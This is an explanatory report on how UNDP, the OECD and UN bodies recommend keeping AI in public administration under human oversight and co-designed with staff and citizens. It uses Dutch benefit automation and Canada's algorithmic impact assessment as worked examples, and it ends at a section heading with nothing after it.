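# Human oversight and co-design of AI in public administration: the recommendations of UNDP, the OECD and UN bodies

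## How government offices use AI, and who decides

Government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort documents, check tax returns, pick out benefit claims that may be fraudulent, answer questions from the public and draft officials' paperwork. Some of this work is routine administration, but some feeds into decisions about particular people, such as whether a family receives a benefit or whether a social worker looks into a report about a child. Several international bodies broadly agree that AI should support officials' decisions without replacing them, that frontline staff and the people affected should help design the systems, and that the systems should stay under human oversight. Human oversight means that people can watch a system, correct or stop it, and answer for its results.

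The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is the UN's development agency and works with governments mainly in poorer countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, and collects comparable data on them and drafts common standards. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, also works on the ethics of new technologies. The UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration consists of 24 specialists who serve in a personal capacity and advise the UN's Economic and Social Council on how governments run themselves. Most of what these bodies publish on AI in government is advice that ministries are not legally required to follow. Binding rules come from national legislatures and courts and, in Europe, from EU law.

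### How common it is

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries that answered its survey use AI somewhere in government. Thirty-one (86%) use it for internal processes, 27 (75%) in public services and 13 (36%) in policymaking. In the previous round, which covered 33 countries, the shares were 70%, 67% and 33%.

The OECD labels the newer figures 2025, but they describe 2023 and 2024, and they omit Germany and the United States, which did not take part. Because the figures count countries, a government with one chatbot in one ministry scores the same under public services as a government with AI in every benefits office. A figure of 75% therefore does not measure how many claims or permits involve AI.

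About 64% of the countries in the survey use generative AI, the kind that writes text, most often to help public servants draft documents and find information. The OECD sees this as caution, with governments mostly using the newest tools to assist staff and keeping them away from high-stakes decisions. Older and simpler software has a much larger role in making decisions.

### Four kinds of system

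The term "AI" covers very different systems. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for often treating AI as one thing. They sort government systems into five types according to what people can do with them, such as whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result. For understanding an official's job, it is enough to group systems more roughly, by whether the official receives a ready-made result, a number, a draft or completed work.

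In a system of fixed rules, programmers translate the conditions in a law or policy into code, and the software applies them to each case to produce a ready-made result. Florida's ACCESS platform, which determines eligibility for public benefits, works this way. Scholars disagree about whether to call such systems AI, since they don't learn from data. Their logic is open to inspection, but it can still be unfair or incorrect. Failures have typically come from programmers who coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy in translating it. Rystrøm and colleagues also give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which looks neutral but could exclude women on maternity leave.

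A risk score is a number that ranks people or cases by the predicted chance of some outcome. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its developers used logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each fact about a family a weight, and fitted the weights to past child welfare records. The official has to decide how much the score should count alongside everything else in the file. Experts can read the weights in the Allegheny tool, but some other scoring models are too complex for that, so auditors have to run test cases through them and study the results.

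Text generators are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of writing and have many uses. South Korea's e-RFP system drafts requests for proposals, the documents agencies use to invite firms to bid for contracts, and helps officials follow procurement rules. The OECD reports that the system cut preparation time by 70%. Officials can edit or discard its drafts, but they lose this safeguard when generated text goes straight to the public. For example, New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local regulation, produced false advice that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

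An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little direction, so an official may see only the finished work. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of Estonia's Bürokratt, which began as a chatbot with hand-written rules. Its developers are adding a language model that can query state databases to handle complicated requests, and the long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different government departments. As of June 2026, the system was still an early version of this idea.

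### One benefit claim under different arrangements

The kind of system does not determine who decides, because an agency can use the same software and give people quite different roles in the process. A claim for Dutch child benefit is a convenient example because *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces its route.

When parents register a birth with their municipality, the record passes to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays child benefit. Software there prepares an application, which the parents can check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the necessary information. The amount changes automatically when the child turns 6 or 12, and the parents receive a written decision only if they ask for one.

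For the 77%, the decision is automated because it takes effect without an official judging the case. Suppose the agency kept the software but sent every result to a caseworker as a proposal. The caseworker would compare it with the file, perhaps ring the family, and then decide. This would be decision support with a human in the loop, because a person approves or makes each decision that the system informs. The scheme had just under two million claimants in 2014, so an agency might not want caseworkers to review every result.

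Keeping a human on the loop is cheaper. The software makes the payments, and an official monitors the decisions and steps in on exceptions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes how this could work in a welfare office. The software should alert an official and transfer the case if an applicant's income records contradict the declared income, or if there are signs of undocumented hardship. The alert is the weak point, because automated systems are often bad at detecting the limits of their own competence, as the EDPS warns. If an unusual family's data looked ordinary, the software would make the ordinary decision, and the official would have no reason to open the file.

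Both terms appear in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers, wrote for the European Commission. The group also advised that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The Commission repeated this rule of thumb in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

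Under institutional oversight, committees, auditors, courts or parliaments control the system as a whole and need not review individual claims. Auditors might sample past decisions, both refusals and awards, and look for patterns. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives sampling 10% of the logs as an example, and asks for outside audits that examine the operators' role as well as the software. It also asks agencies to give operators the authority to halt an entire system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. That authority matters in a benefits office because a wrongly coded rule produces the same mistake in every claim it affects, and correcting one family's payment (an override) leaves the others wrong.

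An agency can combine these arrangements, and most legal systems require it to combine some. In the Netherlands, for example, a parent can lodge an objection and then go to court even if no official has read their claim.

The distinction between decision support and automated decision is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on what the caseworker does with the system's proposal. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person formally makes the decision. It recommends that agencies whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat that system as though it were operating alone. This is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to apply because an agency's formal structure does not show how heavily its staff rely on a system.

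### Why frontline discretion matters

All of this assumes that an official's judgement is worth keeping. The standard account of that judgement is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have discretion, meaning they can choose between courses of action within the rules. He argued that their combined decisions and routines become the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended.

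More rules do not necessarily reduce this freedom. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations in the United States were so long and changed so often that staff could apply them only selectively. Staff also found ways round rules they thought wrong. For example, American veterans' hospitals were once barred from treating outpatients unless they were awaiting admission, and doctors seem to have used this exception for patients they did not expect to admit. When the hospitals began to offer outpatient care openly, the number of patients under the exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months.

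Lipsky thought discretion would survive mainly because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme, and because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartial treatment. He doubted that society was ready to leave decisions about people to machines. But he was also critical of the results of discretion, because heavy caseloads and thin resources push staff into shortcuts. They ration their time, favour the applicants who are easiest to help, fall back on stereotypes and rubber-stamp applications. The officials who are supposed to weigh an AI system's advice are often these same overloaded staff.

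*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed such jobs at the Dutch student grants office over several decades. Officials there once had enormous latitude. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw one student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To automate each step, the office had to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 made the change official, and form processors replaced the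 old allocating officers.

Bovens and Zouridis call this middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the next stage, the system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data and software handles routine cases from beginning to end. The remaining staff build the systems, manage them, or answer questions and objections. Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in this. An official might look out of the window to see whether an applicant came by car, but software does not. They also cite research on similar agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when expert systems fully supported them.

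Discretion had moved to the system designers, who decide what a vague legal term will mean in code and how one agency's data will feed into another's. An administrative court rejected the way designers of the student grants system had turned the travel expense rules into an algorithm. A caseworker reviewing one file has little control over such choices, which is a fairly strong reason to involve frontline staff and claimants when an agency designs a system. The phrase "supporting officials' decisions" can also describe very little of what happens in an office where officials stopped making most of the decisions decades ago.

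The Dutch history covers only part of government. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under detailed law, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Even in those agencies, frontline staff have kept some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite later research in which inspectors found ways to protect theirs, and note that staff who enter the data can still influence the result. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion between levels of an organisation, reducing it in repetitive work and sometimes increasing it in complex work. Their paper is conceptual and uses cases as illustrations. One is SALER, a tool in the Spanish region of Valencia that warns civil servants of irregularities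 in public procurement and lets them disregard the warning.

Discretion seems to have kept shifting to the people who design the systems. By 2020 Zouridis and colleagues judged that IT engineers in system-level agencies had gained discretion since 2000, as small teams constantly proposed new applications and links between databases. Data analysts had joined them and decided, among other things, which kinds of cases counted as a risk. Rules to limit the analysts' freedom were only beginning to appear.

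## What UNDP, the OECD and UN bodies ask for, and why

If designers now hold much of the discretion that caseworkers used to have, an official who checks results at the end gets involved rather late. UNDP, the OECD and the UN's public administration experts want people involved earlier as well, while an agency is still deciding what to build. They give different reasons for this and differ on how cautious governments should be.

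### UNDP and a caseworker in 2040

*Why AI in the Public Sector Must Be Shaped, Not Just Deployed* (Lokanathan, Siddiqui and Oprunenco, 2025) sets out the view of UNDP's innovation team for Asia and the Pacific. Governments there feel pressure to adopt AI while they are still learning to govern it. Ministries run pilots without planning who will maintain the tools, and they buy systems faster than they write procurement rules. The team thinks the COVID-19 pandemic showed that many governments had outsourced core digital work and found it hard to challenge their vendors. It expects commercial and geopolitical interests to shape AI unless public institutions become stronger.

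The team works from four principles, which it calls "a compass, not a prescription". Agencies should start with a problem that matters to citizens and institutions, and avoid ready-made AI products that have no clear use yet. They should test ideas with frontline workers and affected communities, because this builds trust and makes the result more relevant. They should learn from quick, small trials, publish both failures and successes, and apply stronger safeguards to riskier uses. Finally, they should build their own skills and rules, since the team thinks looking after AI is harder than the technology itself.

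To illustrate, the team imagines a caseworker in 2040 in Batticaloa, a historically underserved district on Sri Lanka's east coast. The caseworker's dashboard flags a household. Its membership has changed recently, and the software has found a discrepancy in how the eligibility rules treat it. "The AI hasn't made a decision," the team writes. The caseworker looks into the case, confirms that the family is at risk of missing out on support, and arranges it.

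In the imagined history behind this scene, Sri Lanka introduced algorithms only after caseworkers and auditors had helped design them. Frontline staff, auditors and local people then reviewed each pilot, and agencies changed their data-sharing rules so that they could find excluded households. Auditors involved at the design stage can ask for the records they will later need to check the system, but they may then judge it less independently.

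The story also features an easy case, because a wrong flag wastes some of the caseworker's time but doesn't harm the family. A flag for suspected fraud can lead to an investigation or a stopped payment, so the quality of the caseworker's check would matter much more.

The team's projects were at an early stage in May 2025. It was developing two uses of AI with partners in Sri Lanka, as test beds for institutions and regulators. In Malaysia, it was exploring how AI could make social protection more inclusive. In Indonesia, it had helped secure funding for STRIVE, a village planning platform that UNDP developed with the Ministry of Villages and that draws on residents' views. Lokanathan and colleagues report no results from these projects, so their article explains UNDP's reasoning but does not show that the approach works.

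Their most contestable claim is that governance and innovation "must co-evolve", because a government that waits for perfect rules may never start, and because institutions find out which rules they need by running trials. They add that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles rely on capabilities that many countries lack. But a trial in a benefits office involves real claimants, who can be harmed by the mistakes the institution learns from. They therefore propose keeping experiments low-risk, for example through shadow deployment, in which a new system runs beside the existing process without affecting decisions. Yet recognising which experiments are low-risk takes some of the expertise these governments are short of.

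### Which decisions UNDP keeps for people

UNDP's own AI policy is stricter. Under the third of its eight principles, decisions "shall remain human-led" if they involve ethical judgement or legal obligations, affect people's rights, or determine who receives services and resources.

This rule applies to certain kinds of decision, however small the risk in a particular case. If a government adopted it, it would cover the Dutch child benefit payments that software decides without an official, because each payment allocates public money. Whether those payments would break the rule depends on the meaning of "human-led", which UNDP's public summary of the policy does not define. The term could mean that a person must approve each payment, or only that officials must write the payment rules and deal with objections.

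UNDP argues more broadly that institutions should deliberately govern the direction AI takes, a theme of its 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*. Its 2026 essay *Seeing Around the Bend* argues that choices about data, procurement and public oversight will shape whether AI expands people's agency, roughly their power to influence what happens to them, or reinforces inequality. Most countries will not build the most advanced models, but they will still be responsible for what imported systems do to their people. A faulty system might delay a welfare payment or misidentify someone, and the person affected needs a way to challenge the result.

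UNDP also thinks that people overlook officials' lack of knowledge as an obstacle. Even in a country with good infrastructure and a national strategy, the officials with the power to decide may not know enough to commission AI or question it. UNDP therefore wants to train officials to "interrogate AI systems" and help design them. Its case for human oversight depends on this training. An untrained official can still approve each decision, but there is less reason to expect the approval to improve anything.

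### The OECD's enablers, guardrails and engagement

In *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the OECD combined its advice into one framework of enablers, guardrails and engagement. The seven enablers, which a government needs before it can use AI well, are governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships. Guardrails manage the risks through laws, guidance, transparency, risk assessments and oversight bodies. Engagement means involving citizens, civil servants and other countries. The OECD suggests that governments proceed step by step as their capacity grows.

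The OECD worries more than UNDP does that governments will use too little AI. It warns that guardrails, and the way people interpret them, can be "a leading driver in risk aversion", which leads to inaction and missed opportunities. To explain this, it cites Jennifer Pahlka, a co-founder of the government technology organisation Code for America, who observed that laws lose their intended flexibility as they pass down a tall hierarchy. A cautious clause in a statute can become an outright ban by the time it reaches a benefits office.

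The OECD's remedy is to match safeguards to risk and remove those that do more harm than good. It also suggests that official guidance could acknowledge that AI, like other human activities, can't be free of risk, and could encourage experienced public servants to use their judgement. This differs from UNDP's internal policy. A routine, low-risk decision about access to a service must stay human-led under UNDP's principle, but might need few safeguards under the OECD's approach.

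The OECD accepts that voluntary measures may fail to prevent or remedy harm from AI at work, and advises governments to consider binding measures in important areas. It warns that inadequate audits can create false confidence and shield badly designed systems from scrutiny. It also tells governments to ask whether AI is the right tool, citing the research organisation RAND, which found that two main causes of failed AI projects are a poor understanding of the problem and the use of AI where nobody needed it.

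The OECD lists oversight among its guardrails, by which it mostly means institutional oversight by bodies outside the executive, such as audit offices, ombudsmen and parliaments. It uses "monitoring" for bodies inside the executive.

The OECD discusses civil servants mainly under engagement. It wants them involved because AI changes their jobs and because they have experience of delivering services that developers can use. Agencies should explain to staff what a project is for, how it may affect their work and what the agency will do about any harm. Staff should be able to raise concerns and contribute ideas. The OECD wants unions involved too, because they negotiate working conditions, and it calls social dialogue and collective bargaining "essential for successful AI adoption in government". Part of this is a labour argument, since staff could have a right to a say in changes to their jobs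 even if nothing they said improved the system.

The OECD recommends interviewing and observing the people who will use a system, including them in testing, and running small experiments before a wider launch. It describes this as giving users an active role in co-design. Strictly, co-design means that frontline staff or affected people share in decisions about what an agency builds, whereas in consultation they give their views and the agency makes every decision. Interviews and observation alone would not meet this stricter definition. The international bodies seldom make this distinction, so an agency could follow much of their advice on participation without giving up any control.

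The OECD also recommends citizens' assemblies for questions about values and long-term trade-offs, such as where to allow facial recognition. Organisers select members at random to represent a community, and the members study the subject, deliberate and make recommendations. In 2024 the Belgian presidency of the Council of the EU convened 60 Belgians to discuss AI in this way. The OECD expects such involvement to increase trust and legitimacy and produce systems that better reflect people's needs. Although these assemblies are demanding, they too are a form of consultation, since they only make recommendations.

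### Audit offices, parliaments and a cautious resolution

The UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration put more weight on who is accountable when something goes wrong. Its main statement is *Ensuring transparency and accountability of artificial intelligence systems in public administration* (2025), a brief from its April session that year. The committee called robust human oversight "crucial" to making AI systems ethical, transparent and accountable. It wanted every AI initiative to have a clear owner, so that people could seek a remedy. It also wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI, receive an explanation of its decisions and be able to challenge them, in court if necessary.

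Like UNDP, the committee encouraged experiments, but it wanted them run in controlled environments before wider use and overseen by a specialised supervisory body at the centre of government. That body would assess risks, enforce regulations and train public servants. A government with little capacity might struggle to staff it, and UNDP's Asia-Pacific team had this sort of difficulty in mind when it objected to putting governance first.

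The committee was less specific about participation than UNDP or the OECD. It wanted "stakeholders" to take part in developing and evaluating systems, and the public to take part in impact assessments, but it did not single out frontline staff. It used "co-creation" to mean working with private firms, including start-ups that sell technology to governments.

Member states endorsed a more modest text, the committee's draft resolution in the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration's *Report on the twenty-fourth session* (2025). It has two paragraphs on AI, neither of which mentions co-design or human oversight of decisions. One stresses that governments need to identify principles and priorities for public-sector AI, with safeguards that promote algorithmic transparency, equity and public trust. The other encourages the international association of supreme audit institutions, the offices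 that audit national governments, to develop common ways of auditing AI and to help less advanced members.

On 30 July 2025, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) adopted its resolution on the *Report of the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* (2025) without a vote and kept the paragraph on auditors. Adoption without a vote is weak evidence of support for the fuller position, because the draft asked so little of governments.

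The committee returned to the subject in April 2026. Its chair, Rolf Alter, later told the Council that AI should expand what public administrations can do. He said this should come with clear arrangements for procurement, human oversight, auditability and inclusion, and with safeguards for human rights and against bias. No delegation asked to speak before the Council adopted that year's resolution on the committee's report, according to an automatic UN transcript.

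UNDP has tried to interest legislators in AI. Its guidance note of October 2026, *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from parliaments' existing powers to make laws, hold governments to account and bring citizens' views into the rules. More than 200 parliamentarians and experts from around 70 countries had earlier attended a conference that UNDP organised with two associations of parliaments. According to UNDP's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI*, parliaments chose in the resulting Kuala Lumpur Declaration to learn more about AI and strengthen their oversight. UNDP's *Harnessing AI for Human Development requires future-proofed parliaments* describes the practical help on offer, including resources for tracking AI's effects, specialist training for members and committees, and support for public hearings.

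Parliamentary oversight could suit a largely automated benefits office, because a committee can call in the people who designed the system and ask why they coded a legal term as they did.

### A toolbox for cities

The most recent guidance is a toolbox for city governments from United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), launched on 4 November 2026 according to U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*. The UN bodies leading U4SSC include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and UN-Habitat, which works on cities and housing. Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first pilot cities, and the organisers have invited others to try the toolbox in 2027, so there is little experience of it yet. ITU describes the first instalment as a set of principles with an eight-step cycle for carrying out projects,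 safeguards that depend on the level of risk, and practical templates.

*New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (Gibson, 2026) reports the guide's four core rules. Cities should start with an urban problem rather than the technology. They should also keep public decisions under meaningful human control, strengthen safeguards as the possible effects grow, and recognise that deciding against an AI system can be the responsible choice.

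The last rule matters for co-design because residents who can only suggest improvements to a system the city has already chosen have much less influence than residents who can persuade the city not to buy one. UNDP and the OECD also advise agencies to begin with the problem, which could also lead them to buy nothing, but the toolbox makes refusal an explicit option.

For human control to be meaningful, officials need enough understanding to question a system's output, time to consider it and authority to depart from it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026). These conditions address the objection that an overworked official will approve anything. They also make human control harder to provide, since Lipsky's frontline workers lacked time more than anything else.

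The appropriate form of control also varies with the task. In examples from MoveTheNeedle.news, a planning officer who reads an AI summary of an application before deciding on it is "in the loop", while a traffic controller who supervises automatic signals and intervenes when necessary is "on the loop". In eThekwini, the South African municipality that includes Durban, a UN-backed tool called BEAM finds rooftops in aerial and satellite images. It has mapped more than 1.5 million building footprints and cut mapping time from months to about 72 hours. Officials still decide which communities receive investment and have to justify their choice. This fits the slogan that AI should support decisions without replacing them well, partly because BEAM maps buildings and does not recommend where to invest.

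In July 2026, ITU published a guide to "autonomous cities", which increasingly manage their services "with minimal human intervention". The guide also calls for strong governance and human oversight. These aims are compatible if oversight means supervising a whole system, but hard to reconcile if a person has to approve each decision.

### Four reasons and what each predicts

The bodies tend to give their reasons together, so trust, fairness, accountability and better services all seem to follow from the same policy. These are at least four separate claims, and some could be true while others are false.

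One reason given for involving people is that they will catch the software's mistakes. The caseworker in Batticaloa checks the flag before acting on it, and the OECD expects small trials with users to reveal risks before an agency expands a system. If this is right, officials and software together should make fewer errors than software alone. But officials can also introduce new errors. Suppose that software decides 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. If officials correct 6 of these but also overturn 8 decisions that were right, there are now 12 errors. Review reduces errors only if officials' overrides are right more often than they are wrong. Officials using the software should also make fewer errors than officials working without it, or the agency couldn't justify buying it on grounds of accuracy.

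The Committee of Experts' argument about responsibility could hold even if officials corrected none of a system's errors, because a person harmed by the system needs to know who must answer for it. If human oversight meets this need, people should be able to find the responsible official or agency, that official or agency should have the power to put things right, and people should get remedies more reliably than when software decides alone. The claim would look doubtful if agencies blamed their vendors, or blamed caseworkers who lacked the time or authority to disagree with the system.

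However, clear responsibility does not necessarily require a person to approve each case. A minister or agency head could answer for a fully automated system if claimants had a working way to appeal. Evidence that people benefit from appeals and from naming who is responsible for a system would support the committee's position, but it would not show that a person must be involved in each decision.

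Of the reasons for public engagement, the OECD stresses legitimacy most. People may accept a decision more readily, especially one that goes against them, if an official made it or if people like them helped to shape the system. Researchers can test this by presenting the same decision with different accounts of how the agency reached it. They can also test whether trust depends on real influence by checking whether it falls when people learn that the official clicked "approve" without reading the file, or that the agency ignored everything residents said. If it doesn't fall, human oversight may be creating unwarranted confidence, much as the OECD fears that weak audits do. Surveys cannot settle the whole question, because claimants may have a legal or moral right to a hearing even if hearings don't make them more satisfied.

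The remaining reason is that frontline staff and residents have local knowledge that is missing from the data and that designers cannot easily learn. Gibson quotes Anacláudia Rossbach, who heads UN-Habitat, making this point about informal settlements when the toolbox appeared. She said that cities must address gaps in data and give residents a meaningful part in decisions. UNDP notes that AI effectively supports fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a system from abroad may misinterpret the people it is supposed to serve.

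If local knowledge matters, co-designed systems should differ in substance from those that specialists build alone. Their developers might use different data, look for families who are missing out on benefits instead of families who may be cheating, or abandon the project. Agencies should also find fewer serious faults in them after launch. Co-design should have a larger effect than consultation, because an agency that only consults keeps every decision and can hear what a caseworker knows without changing the system.

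## The mechanisms proposed, step by step

UNDP's imagined caseworker in Batticaloa used software to look for families who were missing out on support. A similar tool for a real benefit can show how the proposed safeguards would work. Canada pays low-income pensioners a tax-free Guaranteed Income Supplement. Administrative data show that some eligible seniors do not receive it, according to the *Guaranteed Income Supplement (GIS) Final Report* by ESDC Lab, the in-house lab of the department responsible, Employment and Social Development Canada.

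Suppose the department wants a tool that compares pension records with tax records and scores each household on how likely it is to be owed the supplement. Caseworkers would contact the high-scoring households, check their circumstances and help them claim, and an official would decide each claim. Existing Canadian rules would apply to such a tool.

### Deciding whether to build it

UNDP and the OECD both tell agencies to start with the problem. Here the problem is unclaimed money, and the right remedy depends on why people don't claim it. Some pensioners may never have heard of the supplement, while others may give up on the form. To find out, managers could use "sludge audits", structured reviews of where people drop out of a process or waste effort, which are described in the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*. If most applicants gave up on the same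 page, a shorter form might help more than a score. The ESDC Lab's most striking solutions were changes to legislation, which don't require AI.

At this stage the department's managers can stop the project simply because they don't need it. Stopping is also easiest now, before anyone has signed a contract or started to depend on the tool.

If the managers go ahead, caseworkers and pensioners would help decide what to build in co-design sessions. Caseworkers might point out that a spouse's death changes a household's income long before the change appears in tax records. Pensioners might object that an unexpected phone call about their income sounds like a scam, and ask for a letter first. The group could also decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional family found.

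The difference between co-design and consultation matters most when participants don't want the tool. They can stop it only if the department has agreed in advance not to proceed without their consent, and UNDP's and the OECD's advice doesn't oblige it to agree to this. Canada's rules are also weak on this point. Departments must complete a questionnaire, published in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), in which officials record whether they consulted the clients the system will affect most. Officials may answer "no" if they explain why.

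The questionnaire lists "bargaining agents", meaning unions, among the outside groups that a department might consult. Caseworkers' unions would probably want to discuss workloads, retraining and whether managers will judge staff by how often they disagree with the tool. Whether a union can block the tool depends on national law and collective agreements. In Germany, for example, the Federal Staff Representation Act gives staff councils a right of co-determination over technology for monitoring employees. That right might cover a log of each caseworker's overrides. The council would represent staff, so its involvement would protect claimants only indirectly, at best.

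### Scoring the tool in Canada

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects, usually made before the system is used. Its results can determine which safeguards the system needs. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires most federal departments to complete one.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that give an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. This would probably include the benefit finder, although a department might argue that choosing whom to contact is not yet a decision about anyone's rights. The directive does not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. It also does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's founding statute,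 so it would not cover the benefit finder if the agency ran it.

The assessment is an online questionnaire that a department completes at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must publish the result. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The Secretariat is the central department that oversees the directive.

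The points for risk add up to a raw impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The department then divides the score, with any deduction, by 169. A result of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% at Level II (moderate), up to 75% at Level III (high) and anything above that at Level IV (very high).

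The Secretariat's guidance gives the maximum score for each area, and older completed assessments show the points for individual answers. With those as a guide, a rough score for the benefit finder might look like this:

| Area | Maximum | Estimate | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 8 | Elderly clients with low incomes; known problems with the existing service |
| System | 17 | 5 | Assesses people from large sets of records |
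| Algorithm | 15 | 5 | Learns patterns from data, but staff can explain the scores |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | Concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 20 | Moderate effects on income, which could last for months |
| Data | 55 | 27 | Personal information from several linked sources |
| **Total** | **169** | **66** | **39%, or Level II** |

With the deduction, the score would fall to about 56 points, or 33%, which is still Level II. Without it, the correct level would be III only if the estimate were about 20 points too low, or I only if it were about 24 points too high. The deduction matters more near a boundary. For example, a raw score of 48 points is 28%, which is Level II, but the 15% deduction lowers it to 24%, which is Level I.

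The closest real case, from the same department, is a model for sorting old reviews of unemployment benefit, described in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. New information about a claim can trigger a recalculation, and there have been about 300,000 of these a year since 2013. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the "no change" cases and give officers the rest.

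Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, this model scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data. Using several data sources added 4 points, and connecting to other computer systems added another 4. The questions about people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests added only 1 point each, because the department answered that the model would have little or no impact on any of them. It also answered that its clients, people claiming unemployment benefit, were not particularly vulnerable.

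The department reported that the model identified "no change" cases at a rate of 90%. It accepted that the worst outcome would be closing the case of someone who was owed more. If the figure means that one in ten "no change" predictions is wrong, 10,000 closed cases would include 1,000 people whose benefit should have gone up or down. At that time, Level I required neither notice to claimants nor outside review. The department added random manual checks, and officers recalculate the benefit if a claimant asks about their file, but people who don't know about the model have little reason to ask.

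Departments score their own projects, so a department that wants a low level has some room to argue for one. The Secretariat also tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a department that knows less about its system can get a lower score. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify for the full deduction.

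### What each level requires

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the responsibility of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains the draft of these amendments, and the final text may differ in detail. The draft has these main requirements:

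| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice also directs people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
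| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The draft is stricter than the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required no notice for Level I systems and no special approval for systems at Levels I and II.

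At Level II, the benefit finder would need a public notice and a review by an outside expert, and the department would have to publish the review in full or in summary before launch. The directive is less strict than UNDP's "human-led" rule. It would not require a human in the loop, so the tool could send out letters or even award the supplement by itself, if people checked its quality and could override it.

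If the department refused a pensioner's claim, it would have to explain the main factors behind the tool's output and how officers used it. A household that the tool never flagged would receive no decision and therefore no explanation. The questionnaire requires designers to estimate the harm to people whom the system wrongly overlooks. Otherwise, the directive offers little to these people individually, although they are the ones the tool is most likely to fail.

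An assistant deputy minister can stop a Level II system by refusing to approve it. Before launch, this official must also approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Secretariat. But the same official is responsible for the programme that will use the system, and so may want it to go ahead. At higher levels, the power to refuse belongs to people further from the programme: the head of the department at Level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes review by outside experts compulsory from Level II upwards, but the experts have no veto, and the department can publish a critical review and launch anyway. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can impose any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows.

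A change of purpose requires a new assessment. This matters for the benefit finder because the same records could help the government stop payments. Service Canada's *Old Age Security Extended Absence Leave Prioritization* (2024) describes a planned system that would compare border and pension records to find people who had stayed abroad for more than six months, after which they lose the supplement. A human investigator would decide whether to open each case and would hear from the pensioner before deciding it. If the department later used the benefit finder's scores for such investigations, this would be a significant modification under the scope guide. Pensioners who helped design the tool to find unpaid money would have good reason to object.

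### Buying it and trying it out
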